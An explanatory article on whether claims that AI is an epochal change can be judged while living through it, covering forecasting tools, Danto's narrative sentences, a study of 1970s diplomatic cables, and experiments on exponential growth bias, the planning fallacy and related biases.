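# Claims that AI is an epochal change, and how well people judge technological change while living through it

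## What an epochal claim says and how it can be checked

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that people need intelligence to do, such as writing, programming or proving theorems. Large language models, which learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it, brought AI to a wide public from late 2022. Since then company leaders, researchers and commentators have compared AI with electricity, the Industrial Revolution and the invention of farming, and many of them expect a change of that size within years. Others expect a change closer in size to the one the personal computer brought. Both groups are judging the change while living through it, without the hindsight that historians have.

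An epochal claim is a statement that a technology is bringing, or will soon bring, a change on the scale of the largest in history. In a well-known version, Holden Karnofsky of the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy defined "transformative AI" in 2016 as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often take the phrase to mean either a tenfold acceleration of economic growth or the automation of a substantial fraction of cognitive labour, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and people checked. The second could happen without the first if machines took over much office work but growth barely changed.

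### Four parts of one claim

The claim "Within ten years AI will matter more than electricity" is invented, but it resembles real ones. It combines four predictions: what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it, how much it will change society, and by when. Any one of these can be wrong even if the others are right.

The claim doesn't specify what AI will be able to do, and specifying it takes some work. Many forecasts use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but definitions differ a great deal. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives one of the more exact definitions. It requires a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical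 tasks in that occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. Even a system that met this standard in half of those occupations would not qualify.

Whether AI can do a task is a separate question from whether people use it for that task. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked several hundred experts which of three scenarios of AI progress would best fit the world at the end of 2030, and told them to consider only capabilities. It noted that regulation, social norms or slow integration could keep AI from being used for tasks it can do. A capability counted if some system could do the task about as reliably as a 2025 professional, for no more than that professional's pay, even if nobody was using the system.

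Comparing the size of AI's effect with electricity's also requires choosing a date for electricity, because its effect grew over time. Sarma and colleagues cite studies of American manufacturing which found that productivity gains across the sector trailed the first adoption of electric power by two to four decades. It would therefore be fairly easy for AI to exceed the effect electricity had after ten years, and much harder to exceed the effect it has today, when refrigeration, lifts, hospitals and the internet all depend on it.

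The date is also ambiguous, since "ten years" might mean the time until the first working system, until most firms use it, or until its effects appear in economic statistics. Sarma and colleagues separate these three stages and give the example of a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both predictions may be right, even though they seem to conflict, because they refer to different stages.

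Splitting the claim into steps also shows how demanding it is. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that the necessary capability exists by 2036, a 60% chance of wide use by then if it does, and a 40% chance that wide use changes society more than electricity did. The probability of the whole claim is then 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 19%, even though two of the three steps are more likely than not. This calculation assumes that change comes only through wide use, which is usually a fair assumption, but nuclear weapons reordered world politics while only a handful of governments held them.

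### The Technological Richter Scale

The most popular measure of the size of the change is the Technological Richter Scale, from *On the Edge* by Nate Silver, an American statistician and writer on forecasting. It ranks inventions from 1 to 10. As on the earthquake scale it is named after, each level is about ten times as powerful as the one below and about ten times as rare. The blogger thezvi quotes the levels in full in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*.

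| Level | What it takes | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A half-formed idea | A thought in the shower |
| 2 | An idea that someone carries out but never spreads | A better chicken brine known to one family |
| 3 | An idea that enters an official record | A patent or prototype |
| 4 | Somebody pays for it | A product on sale, or rights that a buyer acquires |
| 5 | Commercial success that matters within its category | Cool Ranch Doritos, the leading windshield wipers |
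| 6 | Technology of the year: disrupts its field, with some ripples beyond | Post-it notes (low), the video recorder (high) |
| 7 | Technology of the decade: measurable effect on everyday life | Credit cards (low), social media (high) |
| 8 | Technology of the century: broad disruption throughout society | Automobiles, electricity, the internet |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium: alters the course of human history | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
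| 10 | A new epoch for the planet | Humans becoming the dominant species; AI taking that position from them |

Silver's scale puts electricity and agriculture a full level apart, which on his terms means a factor of ten, though people often mention them together when they talk about AI. The scale also reveals hidden disagreements. Thezvi describes the world in which AI progress fizzles as one where AI is "only internet big", or a level 8, which plenty of people would call a revolution. He would like those who doubt that AI will be transformative to give a number, such as about an 8, so that everyone can see what the argument is about.

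The scale is much weaker as a measuring instrument. Nothing records changes in society the way a seismograph records the motion of the ground, so "ten times as powerful" has no unit. Placements are subjective. Silver puts the blockchain, the technology behind Bitcoin, in the 7s and the microwave oven at 6. Thezvi thinks this absurd, and after running an informal poll of his readers he demoted the blockchain to a low 6 at best. The frequencies are loose as well. Automobiles, electricity and the internet each count as a technology of the century, yet all three reached the public within roughly a hundred years. And when Murphy and colleagues put the scale to their panel, they listed the Industrial Revolution under level 9, which raises the question of whether a single invention should be ranked against a whole group of them.

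The most serious gap is that the scale doesn't specify whether to count only the effects a technology has had so far or also those it could have later. Silver ranks nuclear weapons at 9 partly because they were the first invention that could destroy humanity, but he ranks credit cards by what they have already done. Thezvi, writing when GPT-4 was about the best model available, granted that AI had not yet had the impact of the technologies at level 7 and still held that an 8 was "already baked in". Someone who scored only effects to date would have given a lower number on the same facts, and both scores would have been valid uses of the scale.

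### From a claim to a forecast that can fail

A forecast needs a stated rule for resolving it, that is, for settling whether it was right. Murphy and colleagues asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The institute decides whether a solution stands, five specialists vote on whether the AI's contribution was original, important and unlikely to have come about otherwise, and the answer is no if there is no credible report by the deadline. The researchers also asked about AI's level on the Technological Richter Scale in 2040, and the panel's experts now think level 8 most likely. They call this question "inherently subjective", and it will never be resolved, so they paid prizes for thoughtful reasoning instead.

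The mathematics question is easy to score, but it covers only capability, and nobody can score the question people care about. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a paper on forecasting tournaments, treats this as a trade-off between rigour and relevance, because a rigorous answer to the most important questions may take decades. Forecasters partly get round the problem by asking about nearer events that would be more likely if the large claim were true. People can then argue about how much more likely those events would be.

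Before looking at the details of a new case, a forecaster can ask how often similar things have happened. That frequency is the base rate, and the past cases used to calculate it are the reference class. If level 9 technologies arrive about once in a thousand years, the base rate for one arriving in any given decade is around 1%. This figure depends heavily on the reference class, and people disagree about which past cases are comparable to AI. Counting only technologies that spread as fast as AI, or starting the count in 1750, would give a different figure.

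Starting from the base rate means taking the outside view, which judges a case by how similar cases turned out. The inside view judges the case by its own details. Sarma and colleagues apply both to the spread of AI. For the outside view, they use electrification, which suggests a wait of decades between working technology and visible gains. For the inside view, they note that software travels over the internet almost at once, that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and that a capable enough AI might help with its own adoption. These are decent reasons to expect a shorter delay, but they don't show how much shorter, and enthusiasts for almost any past technology could have listed ways it was special.

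Bayes' rule gives a way of combining the two views. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. At the 1% base rate, the odds that a new technology is epochal are 1 to 99. Suppose the technology produces a demonstration that stuns the experts. If 60% of epochal technologies produce such a demonstration at this stage and only 6% of the others do, the likelihood ratio is 10. The odds become 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%. If 30% of the others do, the ratio drops to 2 and the probability only reaches about 2%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how often technologies that came to little impressed people just as much, which has to be learned from history rather than from the demonstration. Ten newspaper reports of the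 same demonstration still count as one piece of evidence.

### Scoring the forecaster

Two measures help judge forecasters once the outcomes are known. Calibration is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 70% of the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely come true. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also rewards confident forecasts that turn out right. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 is the worst possible.

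Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to an event that happens and 30% to one that does not. The squared errors are 0.04 and 0.09, and their average, the Brier score, is 0.065. A colleague who gives 95% to both has squared errors of 0.0025 and 0.9025, so one confident miss outweighs many confident hits. The colleague's score is about 0.45, which is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% to everything.

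Two forecasts prove little about a forecaster. Calibration can be measured only over many resolved forecasts, and epochal changes are rare by definition, so better scoring cannot fix this problem. Sarma and colleagues observe that experts cannot have a track record on the arrival of AGI, and that good calibration on short-range questions does not guarantee accuracy about unprecedented events. A strong record on elections and wars is still better than no record, but it is indirect evidence.

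### Two ways of being wrong

People can overrate a technology, expecting an epochal change that never comes, or underrate one that goes on to remake society. Examples of one error don't show that the other is rare, because the same people can make both often. Suppose that over some period commentators call 50 technologies epochal and 2 of them are, while another 3 epochal technologies arrive that nobody had singled out. The commentators were wrong about 48 of the 50 technologies they named, and they missed 3 of the 5 that were epochal.

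If enthusiasts make epochal claims about nearly every technology, they are about as likely to make one when the technology isn't epochal as when it is. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so the claim should barely change a listener's beliefs. A long list of failed predictions is a good reason to ignore the next one, but not a good reason to feel sure that it is wrong. Because an epochal claim has four parts, one person can both overrate and underrate the same technology, for example by overestimating how fast people will adopt it while underestimating its eventual effects.

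### Where AI stands in December 2026

Older forecasts need to be compared with the current state of AI, which varies by area. In November a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Independent mathematicians verified the proof, which runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). AI is doing less well at ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard for an employee. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, found that adoption was rapid, though most American firms used AI lightly or not at all. In an analysis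 they mostly finished in June, they judged the effects on jobs and overall productivity small so far. The FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows productivity in that sector growing much faster than in the economy as a whole.

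## Whether a historic change can be recognised at the time

In *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965), the American philosopher Arthur Danto argued that nobody can know the full significance of an event when it happens, because its significance depends partly on what happens later. If he was right, even a complete record of AI today would not settle whether it is an epochal change. Danto was writing about history in general, and his examples are wars, births and poets.

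### Danto's ideal chronicler

Danto imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows everything that happens at the moment it happens, even in other people's minds, and immediately writes it all down without error. He thought even this record would leave out much of what historians most want to say.

A chronicler in 1618 could record that rebels in Prague threw royal officials out of a window and that fighting followed, but could not write "The Thirty Years War begins", because nobody yet knew how long the war would last. Danto called statements like this narrative sentences. They refer to at least two events at different times and describe the earlier one. Historians use them constantly. *The Pasts* (Roth 2012) concludes from this that later events keep adding to the list of true statements about a given time.

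People living through a historic change may fail to recognise it because they don't know what will follow, or because they lack the concept needed to describe it. Uebel (2017), in *Philosophy of History and History of Philosophy of Science*, stresses Danto's example of the poet Petrarch, who could not have intended to open the Renaissance because the concept came later. Reading his mind would therefore not have helped the chronicler. *What did Danto show?*, a paper in the philosophy of science, points out that either obstacle can occur without the other. When an animal population splits, biologists understand what a new species is, but they have to wait many generations to learn whether the split produced one. Old astronomical photographs contained images of black holes before anyone had the concept, and recognising them required that concept but no knowledge of the future.

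Both obstacles affect judgements about AI. A chronicler in 2026 could record how every system performs and what every firm does with it, but could not write "The AI revolution began in 2022", because nobody can know that until the revolution has run some of its course. The best description of the present may also depend on a concept that nobody has thought of yet. Of the four parts of an epochal claim, observers can often check capability as it develops, but Danto's argument applies to the size of the effect on society.

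### Knowing and forecasting

Forecasting requires much less than knowledge. The philosopher of history van den Akker, in *Knowledge and Narrative*, uses Danto's own book as an example. A reader in 1965 might have called it an instant classic and had decent evidence for that prediction. By 1985, when the book was republished, there was a different kind of evidence, because the book had lasted, but the early prediction could still have been sensible. Similarly, someone in 1618 could have put a 10% chance on a war lasting thirty years. Danto's argument rules out certainty, but it doesn't limit how accurate such probabilities can be.

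Some philosophers think the argument proves even less. Virmajoki (2025), in *Defeating the Ideal Chronicler*, objects that it confuses the properties of events with the relations between them. A man becomes an uncle when his sister gives birth in another country, though nothing about him has changed, and a full description of him the day before was still complete. *What did Danto show?* accepts Danto's core argument but calls its practical importance "negligible", because everybody already knows that judgments about unsettled matters have to wait. These are fair philosophical points, but they don't help much with an epochal claim. Such a claim is about exactly this kind of relation between the present and the future, so what matters is how well people guess.

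Famous examples can't show whether people can recognise a historic change at the time, because they leave out everything that people hailed and then forgot. *Predicting history* (Risi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) observes that people hailed the moon landing and the fall of the Berlin Wall as historic at once, and still do. But it also reports that a simple web search found the phrase "historic moment" more than 100 times a month. Hindsight bias, the tendency to believe afterwards that one saw an outcome coming, makes famous examples seem like even stronger evidence. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) cites work suggesting that professional historians are prone to this bias too. It proposes that historians predict what unopened archives contain, but this would test inferences about unknown facts rather than the ability to recognise significance early.

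### Two million diplomatic cables

An ideal test would have one team of experts rate every event as it happened, including the trivial ones, and another team rate the same events a century later. That would take too long, and historians don't agree on where one event ends and the next begins. Risi and colleagues studied documents instead of events, using 1,952,029 US State Department cables from 1973, when the department began storing them electronically, to 1979, the last year then available. Most dealt with routine business such as officials' travel schedules.

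The researchers used the diplomats' own handling marks to estimate how important each cable seemed at the time. They combined 22 such items into a score, with weights based on a close reading of hundreds of cables by two historians who knew the period. A "secret" classification raised the score, as did the mark "Cherokee", which meant that a cable needed the attention of the president or the secretary of state, while labels for administrative matters lowered it.

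The later judgement came from *Foreign Relations of the United States*, an official collection of documents that government historians compile decades after the events. The historians had chosen 1,723 of the cables, or 0.09%.

The diplomats' marks did contain information, since eight of the ten highest-scoring cables concerned the most important events of the period, including the Iranian Revolution and the Vietnamese invasion of Cambodia. The volume of cables was also informative. *Mining Events with Declassified Diplomatic Documents* (2017) looked for sudden bursts of cables on one subject and found that many of the largest seemed to match historical events. But the second-largest burst came from diplomats overusing a label for transport. Smaller bursts also seemed to match recognised events less often. They included the OPEC oil embargo, but also a little-known 1975 United Nations debate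 about the command of foreign forces in South Korea.

Measuring the quality of such a signal takes two numbers. Precision is the share of flagged cables that historians later chose. Recall is the share of chosen cables that the flag caught. In terms of hits, false alarms and misses:

precision = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms)

recall = hits ÷ (hits + misses)

It is easy to get one of these right at the expense of the other. Flagging every cable gives perfect recall and terrible precision, and flagging only the surest case does the reverse. The F1 score combines them and stays low if either is low:

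F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1. Risi and colleagues used the importance-score cutoff that gave the highest F1, first with equal numbers of chosen and unchosen cables and then with more and more unchosen ones. The right-hand column below shows the F1 from flagging every cable, which depends only on the ratio of chosen to unchosen cables.

| Unchosen cables for each chosen one | Best F1, diplomats' marks | F1 from flagging every cable |
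|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| 1,132 (all cables) | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The diplomats' marks on the chosen cables are the same in every row, and only the amount of unimportant material changes, so the fall from 0.86 to 0.05 does not mean their judgement got worse. Compared with flagging everything, the marks become more useful, going from about 1.3 times as good to more than twenty times as good.

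In the full collection, the highest-scoring cables were only four percentage points more likely to be chosen than the lowest-scoring ones, which Scientific American's *Automating History's First Draft* (2019) treats as a sign of weakness. The average chance was 0.09%, so four points is a large relative difference, but it is still a poor basis for calling any one cable historic.

### Why rare events produce so many false alarms

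Risi and colleagues also built a rough stand-in for the ideal chronicler, a machine-learning model that combined many small decision trees and used thousands of features of each cable, including 500 topics extracted from the texts. They trained it on cables from 1973 to 1978 to recognise the kinds historians had chosen, then tested how well it could pick out the 168 chosen cables among the 321,654 from 1979.

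| Cables from 1979 | Diplomats' marks | Machine-learning model |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 17 | 27 |
| False alarms | 753 | 173 |
| Misses | 151 | 141 |
| Precision | 17 ÷ 770 = 2.2% | 27 ÷ 200 = 13.5% |
| Recall | 17 ÷ 168 = 10.1% | 27 ÷ 168 = 16.1% |

About 98 of every 100 cables that the diplomats' marks singled out were left out of the collection. Even the model, which had far more information, was wrong about more than six in seven of the cables it flagged.

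By Bayes' rule, even a good signal can be wrong most of the time when the thing it flags is rare. The diplomats' marks flagged 10.1% of the chosen cables and only 0.23% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 43, which is strong evidence by most standards. But without the marks, the odds that a given cable would be chosen were 1 to 1,914. Multiplying by 43 gives odds of about 1 to 44 for a flagged cable. The same flag would be right 98% of the time if there were equal numbers of chosen and unchosen cables, and 46% of the time if there were 50 unchosen cables for each chosen one.

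How much to trust people who say they are living through a historic change therefore depends heavily on how many other things could have prompted them to say so. At the 1% base rate used earlier for an epochal technology, evidence as strong as the diplomats' marks would raise the probability to about 30%. Nobody has measured the likelihood ratio for judgements about technology, so the 30% is only an illustration. Some writers would also start from much lower odds, because they think any given generation is unlikely to live at a special time.

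Flagging more cables catches more of the important ones but lowers precision. According to Scientific American, the researchers could tune their model to discard 96% of the cables while keeping 80% of those that historians chose. Applied to 1979, those rates would leave about 12,900 cables, of which historians chose roughly 134, or one in a hundred. That would be very useful to an archivist deciding what to read, but of little use to someone trying to work out whether a particular event is historic.

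One of the historians' chosen cables that the model missed was part of a review of the State Department's policy against hiring gay people. It was unclassified and looked administrative, and the model gave it the second-lowest score of any chosen cable. Scholars now see it as part of an important moment in the history of gay rights. The diplomats' marks and the model also tended to catch different cables. Only 3 of the 17 chosen cables that the marks caught were among the model's 27.

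### How far the result applies to technology

Risi and colleagues conclude that Danto was "substantively correct", which slightly overstates what their experiment shows. Danto made a logical point about what an observer can know, and no count of hits and false alarms could confirm or refute it. The experiment measured how hard it is to forecast what historians will select, which is more useful here.

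It is less clear that people exaggerate the importance of their own times, though Matthew Connelly, the historian on the team, spoke to Scientific American of a "narcissism of the present". The diplomats marked their cables as secret or urgent, but never predicted that they would be historic. A confidential approach to a foreign leader needs careful handling whether or not historians will care about it. The researchers also set the cutoff that produced the 753 false alarms. The data show that the marks separate important cables from unimportant ones imperfectly, but not that the diplomats had an inflated sense of their own times.

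The machine-learning model is also an imperfect chronicler. It had some hindsight because it was trained on historians' choices among the earlier cables, and nobody in 1979 could have seen those choices. It was also limited by the technology of its day, and a newer model might do better. Modern language models can't be tested fairly, though, because their training data includes accounts of what happened next. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model that avoids this problem because it was trained only on text from 1913 or earlier. Events after that date were more surprising to it. Such a model could rate the events of 1913 without hindsight, although surprise is not the same as importance.

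The sociologist Emily Erikson pointed out to Scientific American that the historians' selection is itself a judgement by a small number of people. A later generation might choose differently. The historians also left out near-duplicates, and 83 of the model's 173 false alarms dealt with the same subjects as its hits. Counting all 83 as correct would raise the model's precision to 55%, though it would still have missed 141 of the chosen cables, and the same correction would presumably make the diplomats' marks look more accurate too. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (2016) found that 22% of the electronic messages classified as secret had gone missing from the archive, against 6.5% of those with lower classifications. The comparison therefore lacks some of the cables that seemed most important at the time, which may make the diplomats look worse than they were.

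The biggest difficulty in applying the evidence from diplomatic cables to AI is that a technology is very different from a cable. There are far fewer serious candidates for an epochal technology than diplomatic messages, so false alarms should be less overwhelming, at least if people judge only the serious candidates. Diplomats also marked a cable only once, when sending it, while people can watch a technology for decades and change their minds. By the time a technology has spread through the economy, much of what determines its significance has already happened, which weakens Danto's objection somewhat.

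A slow, broad change is harder to recognise for other reasons. There is no single day on which everyone can see it happen, and it can last longer than a lifetime, as the Industrial Revolution did for many people. Those living through it could recognise it only by noticing how modest changes added up over many years.

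## Experiments on how people judge growth, change and time

To notice a change that builds up over years, people need some sense of how fast things are growing, how long the next steps will take and how different life will be afterwards. Since the 1970s, psychologists and economists have tested these abilities in experiments and found several systematic errors. Some would lead people to expect too little of a new technology, and others too much. Very few of the experiments involved technology. Most used savings, epidemics, student essays or people's own personalities, so applying the results to AI needs some justification.

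### Exponential growth bias

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every period. For example, something that doubles every four months doubles six times in two years, which makes it 64 times its starting size. Someone who saw it grow from 1 to 2 in the first four months, and assumed it would keep gaining 1 every four months, would expect it to reach 7 after two years, about a ninth of the actual figure.

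Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage. The psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria published the first experiment on it in 1975, asking people to continue a growing series by intuition. About 90% gave answers below half of the correct one, and two thirds gave less than a tenth, according to the legal scholars Teichman and Zamir (2022). Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, describe a simple formula that fitted such answers well:

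expected growth = α × (true growth)^β

Here α was about 1 and β was typically below 0.2. With a β of 0.2, a person facing the 64-fold growth above would expect the quantity to reach only about 2.3 times its starting size, a far worse estimate than a straight line would give.

These early results call for some caution. In *On getting it right by being wrong*, Hamann (2022) calls a seminal study in this field "seriously flawed" and complains that researchers increasingly cite it. Later experiments with other methods found errors in the same direction, though of very different sizes.

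One of the more careful was by the economists Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (2016). They put questions about growing investments to 569 American adults from a representative panel and paid up to 80 cents for each accurate answer. Participants had a week and could use calculators or ask friends. The economists then estimated each person's accuracy, α (a different α from the one above), with this formula:

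expected growth over T periods = (1 + αi)^T + (1 − α)iT

The parameter α measures how accurately a person accounts for compounding. Someone with an α of 1 compounds correctly, and someone with an α of 0 assumes linear growth. One question concerned $100 growing at 10% per period for 20 periods. The right answer is $673, while a person who ignores compounding would say $300. The sample's average α of 0.54 implies an answer of $378.

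About a third of the participants ignored compounding entirely, and 96% underestimated it to some degree. Neither age nor education went with better answers, and an interactive graph of the growth didn't help. The formulas give very different forecasts for the quantity that doubles every four months:

| How a person treats the growth | Expected size after two years |
|---|---|
| Compounds correctly | 64 |
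| Has the average accuracy that Levy and Tasoff found | 16 |
| Draws a straight line | 7 |
| Uses a fifth of the exponent, as in the 1970s formula | 2.3 |

The bias also seems to matter outside experiments. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, used American household surveys from 1977 and 1983 that included a question about the interest rate on a loan. Households that made larger errors on this question borrowed more and saved less, even after the economists allowed for many other differences. This correlation can't show that the bias caused the debts, but it does suggest that many people stay biased about money, even though they have practice with it and something to lose.

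### What the pandemic experiments added

The Covid-19 pandemic let researchers study people who were living through exponential growth. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked Americans to estimate the number of cases on each of the previous five days. Participants underestimated the growth over those days by 45.7% on average. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so the growth they described was close to linear. Of these experiments, this one most closely resembles watching a technology spread, because participants were judging recent events that the news had covered constantly, and they hadn't been told the growth rule.

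Two further experiments by the same team tested ways to correct the bias. In one, a short warning that cases were doubling every three days made participants' estimates curve upwards more. In the other, everyone learned the doubling time and then predicted the number of cases 15 days ahead. Participants who first made four intermediate guesses, three days apart, gave final estimates 173% higher than those who predicted the final number directly. Both methods also raised support for social distancing. Earlier attempts to correct the bias had mostly failed, and Lammers and colleagues suspect that theirs worked because the threat was personal and constantly in the news.

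People's estimates also depend heavily on how the growth rate is presented. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, described the same epidemic to some participants as growing 26% a day and to others as doubling every three days. The correct answer was about a million cases. The median guess was 15,000 in the first group and 256,000 in the second, so doubling times helped a great deal but still left the median too low by a factor of about four.

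People also misjudge exponential growth when they see it on a chart. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022), 521 people could extend straight trends accurately, so the difficulty is specific to the curve. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, a 2021 experiment with 122 people, found much smaller errors on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity and exponential growth looks like a straight line. Researchers often describe AI progress with doubling times, which should help their readers somewhat.

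Knowing about the bias doesn't necessarily prevent it. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, between 83% and 91% of participants, depending on the wording, expected other people to underestimate the number of cases, and then typically underestimated it themselves. Participants in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* strongly overestimated the accuracy of their own answers. A commentator who correctly warns that people don't understand exponentials may therefore still misjudge them.

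### The planning fallacy

The planning fallacy is the tendency to believe that one's own project will go to plan despite knowing that most similar projects ran late. It usually leads people to expect too much too soon, whereas exponential growth bias leads them to expect too little. Kahneman and Tversky named the planning fallacy in 1979, and the best-known evidence for it comes from *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994).

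Researchers telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were finishing their honours theses. Each student gave a best estimate of when they would submit, then a date assuming everything went as well as it possibly could, and another assuming everything went as badly as it possibly could.

| Estimate | Average number of days | Share of students who finished in time |
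|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 | 48.7% |
| Actual time | 55.5 | |

More than half of the students missed even their worst-case date. The averages leave out four students who still hadn't submitted two semesters later, so the real delay was longer. The estimates were still useful, because students who predicted later dates tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77. Someone who knew about the bias could have made a fairly good forecast by multiplying each best estimate by about 1.6.

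A second experiment, with 104 undergraduates, tested the same thing on ordinary tasks such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle. On average, they were 74% sure of finishing their academic tasks by the dates they gave, but finished only 37% of them by then. For the other tasks, the figures were 70% and 43%. Telling some participants that the researchers would check their accuracy made no difference, which suggests that they weren't just trying to look good. According to *Backward planning*, later studies found the same optimism across a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks.

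In a third experiment, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 71% of their remarks were about their plans and how the work would go. Only 3% were about problems that might arise, and 7% were about any past experience. When the researchers asked about an earlier delay, students tended to blame temporary, outside causes that might not recur. People who see each delay as bad luck make no allowance for it in their next plan.

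This helps to explain why people who build technologies promise too much too soon. Suppose a product needs five steps in sequence, and each has an 80% chance of finishing on time. The chance that all five finish on time is 0.8^5, or about 33%, but a developer who imagines the work going as planned sees five steps that will each probably succeed. A delay in one step also holds up everything after it, while finishing a step early often doesn't speed up the rest.

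Large projects do show delays like this. The planners of the Sydney Opera House expected to finish it in 1963 for $7 million, but a smaller version opened in 1973 for $102 million. Buehler and colleagues point out that the backers of such projects may also be deliberately overoptimistic to win approval. The same doubt applies to the dates that technology companies announce and miss, because people can't tell from an announcement whether the company believed the date or chose it to promote a product.

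In these experiments, the optimistic bias disappeared when the researchers got students to take the outside view by connecting their past experience with the current prediction. When people predicted how long somebody else would take, they overestimated the time. The planning fallacy is therefore a reason to discount a developer's own schedule, but not to think that outsiders are too optimistic about the same technology.

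### Expecting to stay the same

How much a technology matters depends partly on how far people change their habits to use it, and people may be poor judges of that too. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, gave questionnaires to more than 19,000 adults aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much they had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. The psychologists then compared, for example, the changes that 30-year-olds expected by age 40 with the changes that 40-year-olds reported since age 30. At every age, people predicted less change than those a decade older reported.

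People seem to think they have just become who they will always be, a pattern researchers called the end-of-history illusion. It appeared for personality, values and simple preferences such as a favourite food or the name of a best friend. In a smaller experiment with 170 people, some said what they would pay to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, and the average was $129. Others said what they would pay to see a concert that week by the band that had been their favourite ten years earlier, and the average was $80.

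The psychologist Jarrett (2013) raised several good objections in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*. The researchers never followed the same people for ten years, so those looking back may have exaggerated how much they had changed. The band comparison was unfair, since people looking back might have seen their old favourite many times or disliked its later albums. Jarrett's best objection is that predicting no change can be sensible rather than an illusion. A person who expects to become either more or less outgoing, but doesn't know which, does best to predict no change on a scale of outgoingness.

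Quoidbach and colleagues had partial answers. They asked another 1,163 people how much they had changed or would change "as a person", which people could answer without giving a direction, and found the same gap between remembered and predicted change. They also used a separate study that had measured the same Americans about ten years apart. They calculated a correlation between earlier and later personality that would be 1 if nobody had changed. It was 0.52 for the people measured twice, 0.51 for those looking back and 0.65 for those looking ahead. The memories matched the measured change quite well, but the predictions underestimated it. The people measured twice had taken a different personality test from the others, so the comparison is only rough.

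More recent work mostly supports them on personality. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (2026) compared the beliefs of 887 American adults with long-term data on 166,971 people in four countries. Silicon Canals reports that in the typical version of the analysis, people underestimated the net change in the main personality traits 90% of the time. But part of the original pattern may come from reasonable beliefs about ageing. *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* reports that adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open to experience but expected no further increase, which is roughly how openness develops.

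It is doubtful whether the illusion extends to society or technology. In *Forever young* (2024), children aged 4 to 11 showed it when talking about themselves but not about other people. If adults do the same, the illusion affects questions such as "Would you let an AI system teach your children in 2036?" more than questions about what other people will do. Surveys that add up personal intentions would then underestimate how widely people will use a technology.

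Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin described a closely related error, projection bias, in 2003. People with this bias overestimate how long their current preferences will last. A hungry shopper, for example, buys more food than the household will want later in the week. The direction of the error depends on how a person feels at the time. Someone who finds a new gadget unpleasant may wrongly expect never to use it, while someone in the first week of enthusiasm may wrongly expect to use it every day for years.

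### Hindsight and familiarity

Hindsight bias affects how people remember their own predictions. In 1972, before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked Israeli students to estimate the probabilities of possible outcomes, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao Zedong. After the visits, they asked the same students to recall their estimates. The results, published in 1975, showed that students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they really had to the events they believed had happened.

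Past technological shifts look obvious because people remember their forecasts as more accurate than they were. Suppose someone in 1994 gave a 30% chance that the internet would transform shopping, and now remembers having said 60%. On the Brier score, where lower is better, the real forecast scores 0.49 and the remembered one 0.16. People who make this mistake will think big changes are easy to see coming, and may trust their current opinion of AI too much. This applies equally to people who think AI is obviously epochal and people who think it is obviously a fad, since failed technologies also look doomed in retrospect. A dated, written forecast removes the problem because nobody has to rely on memory.

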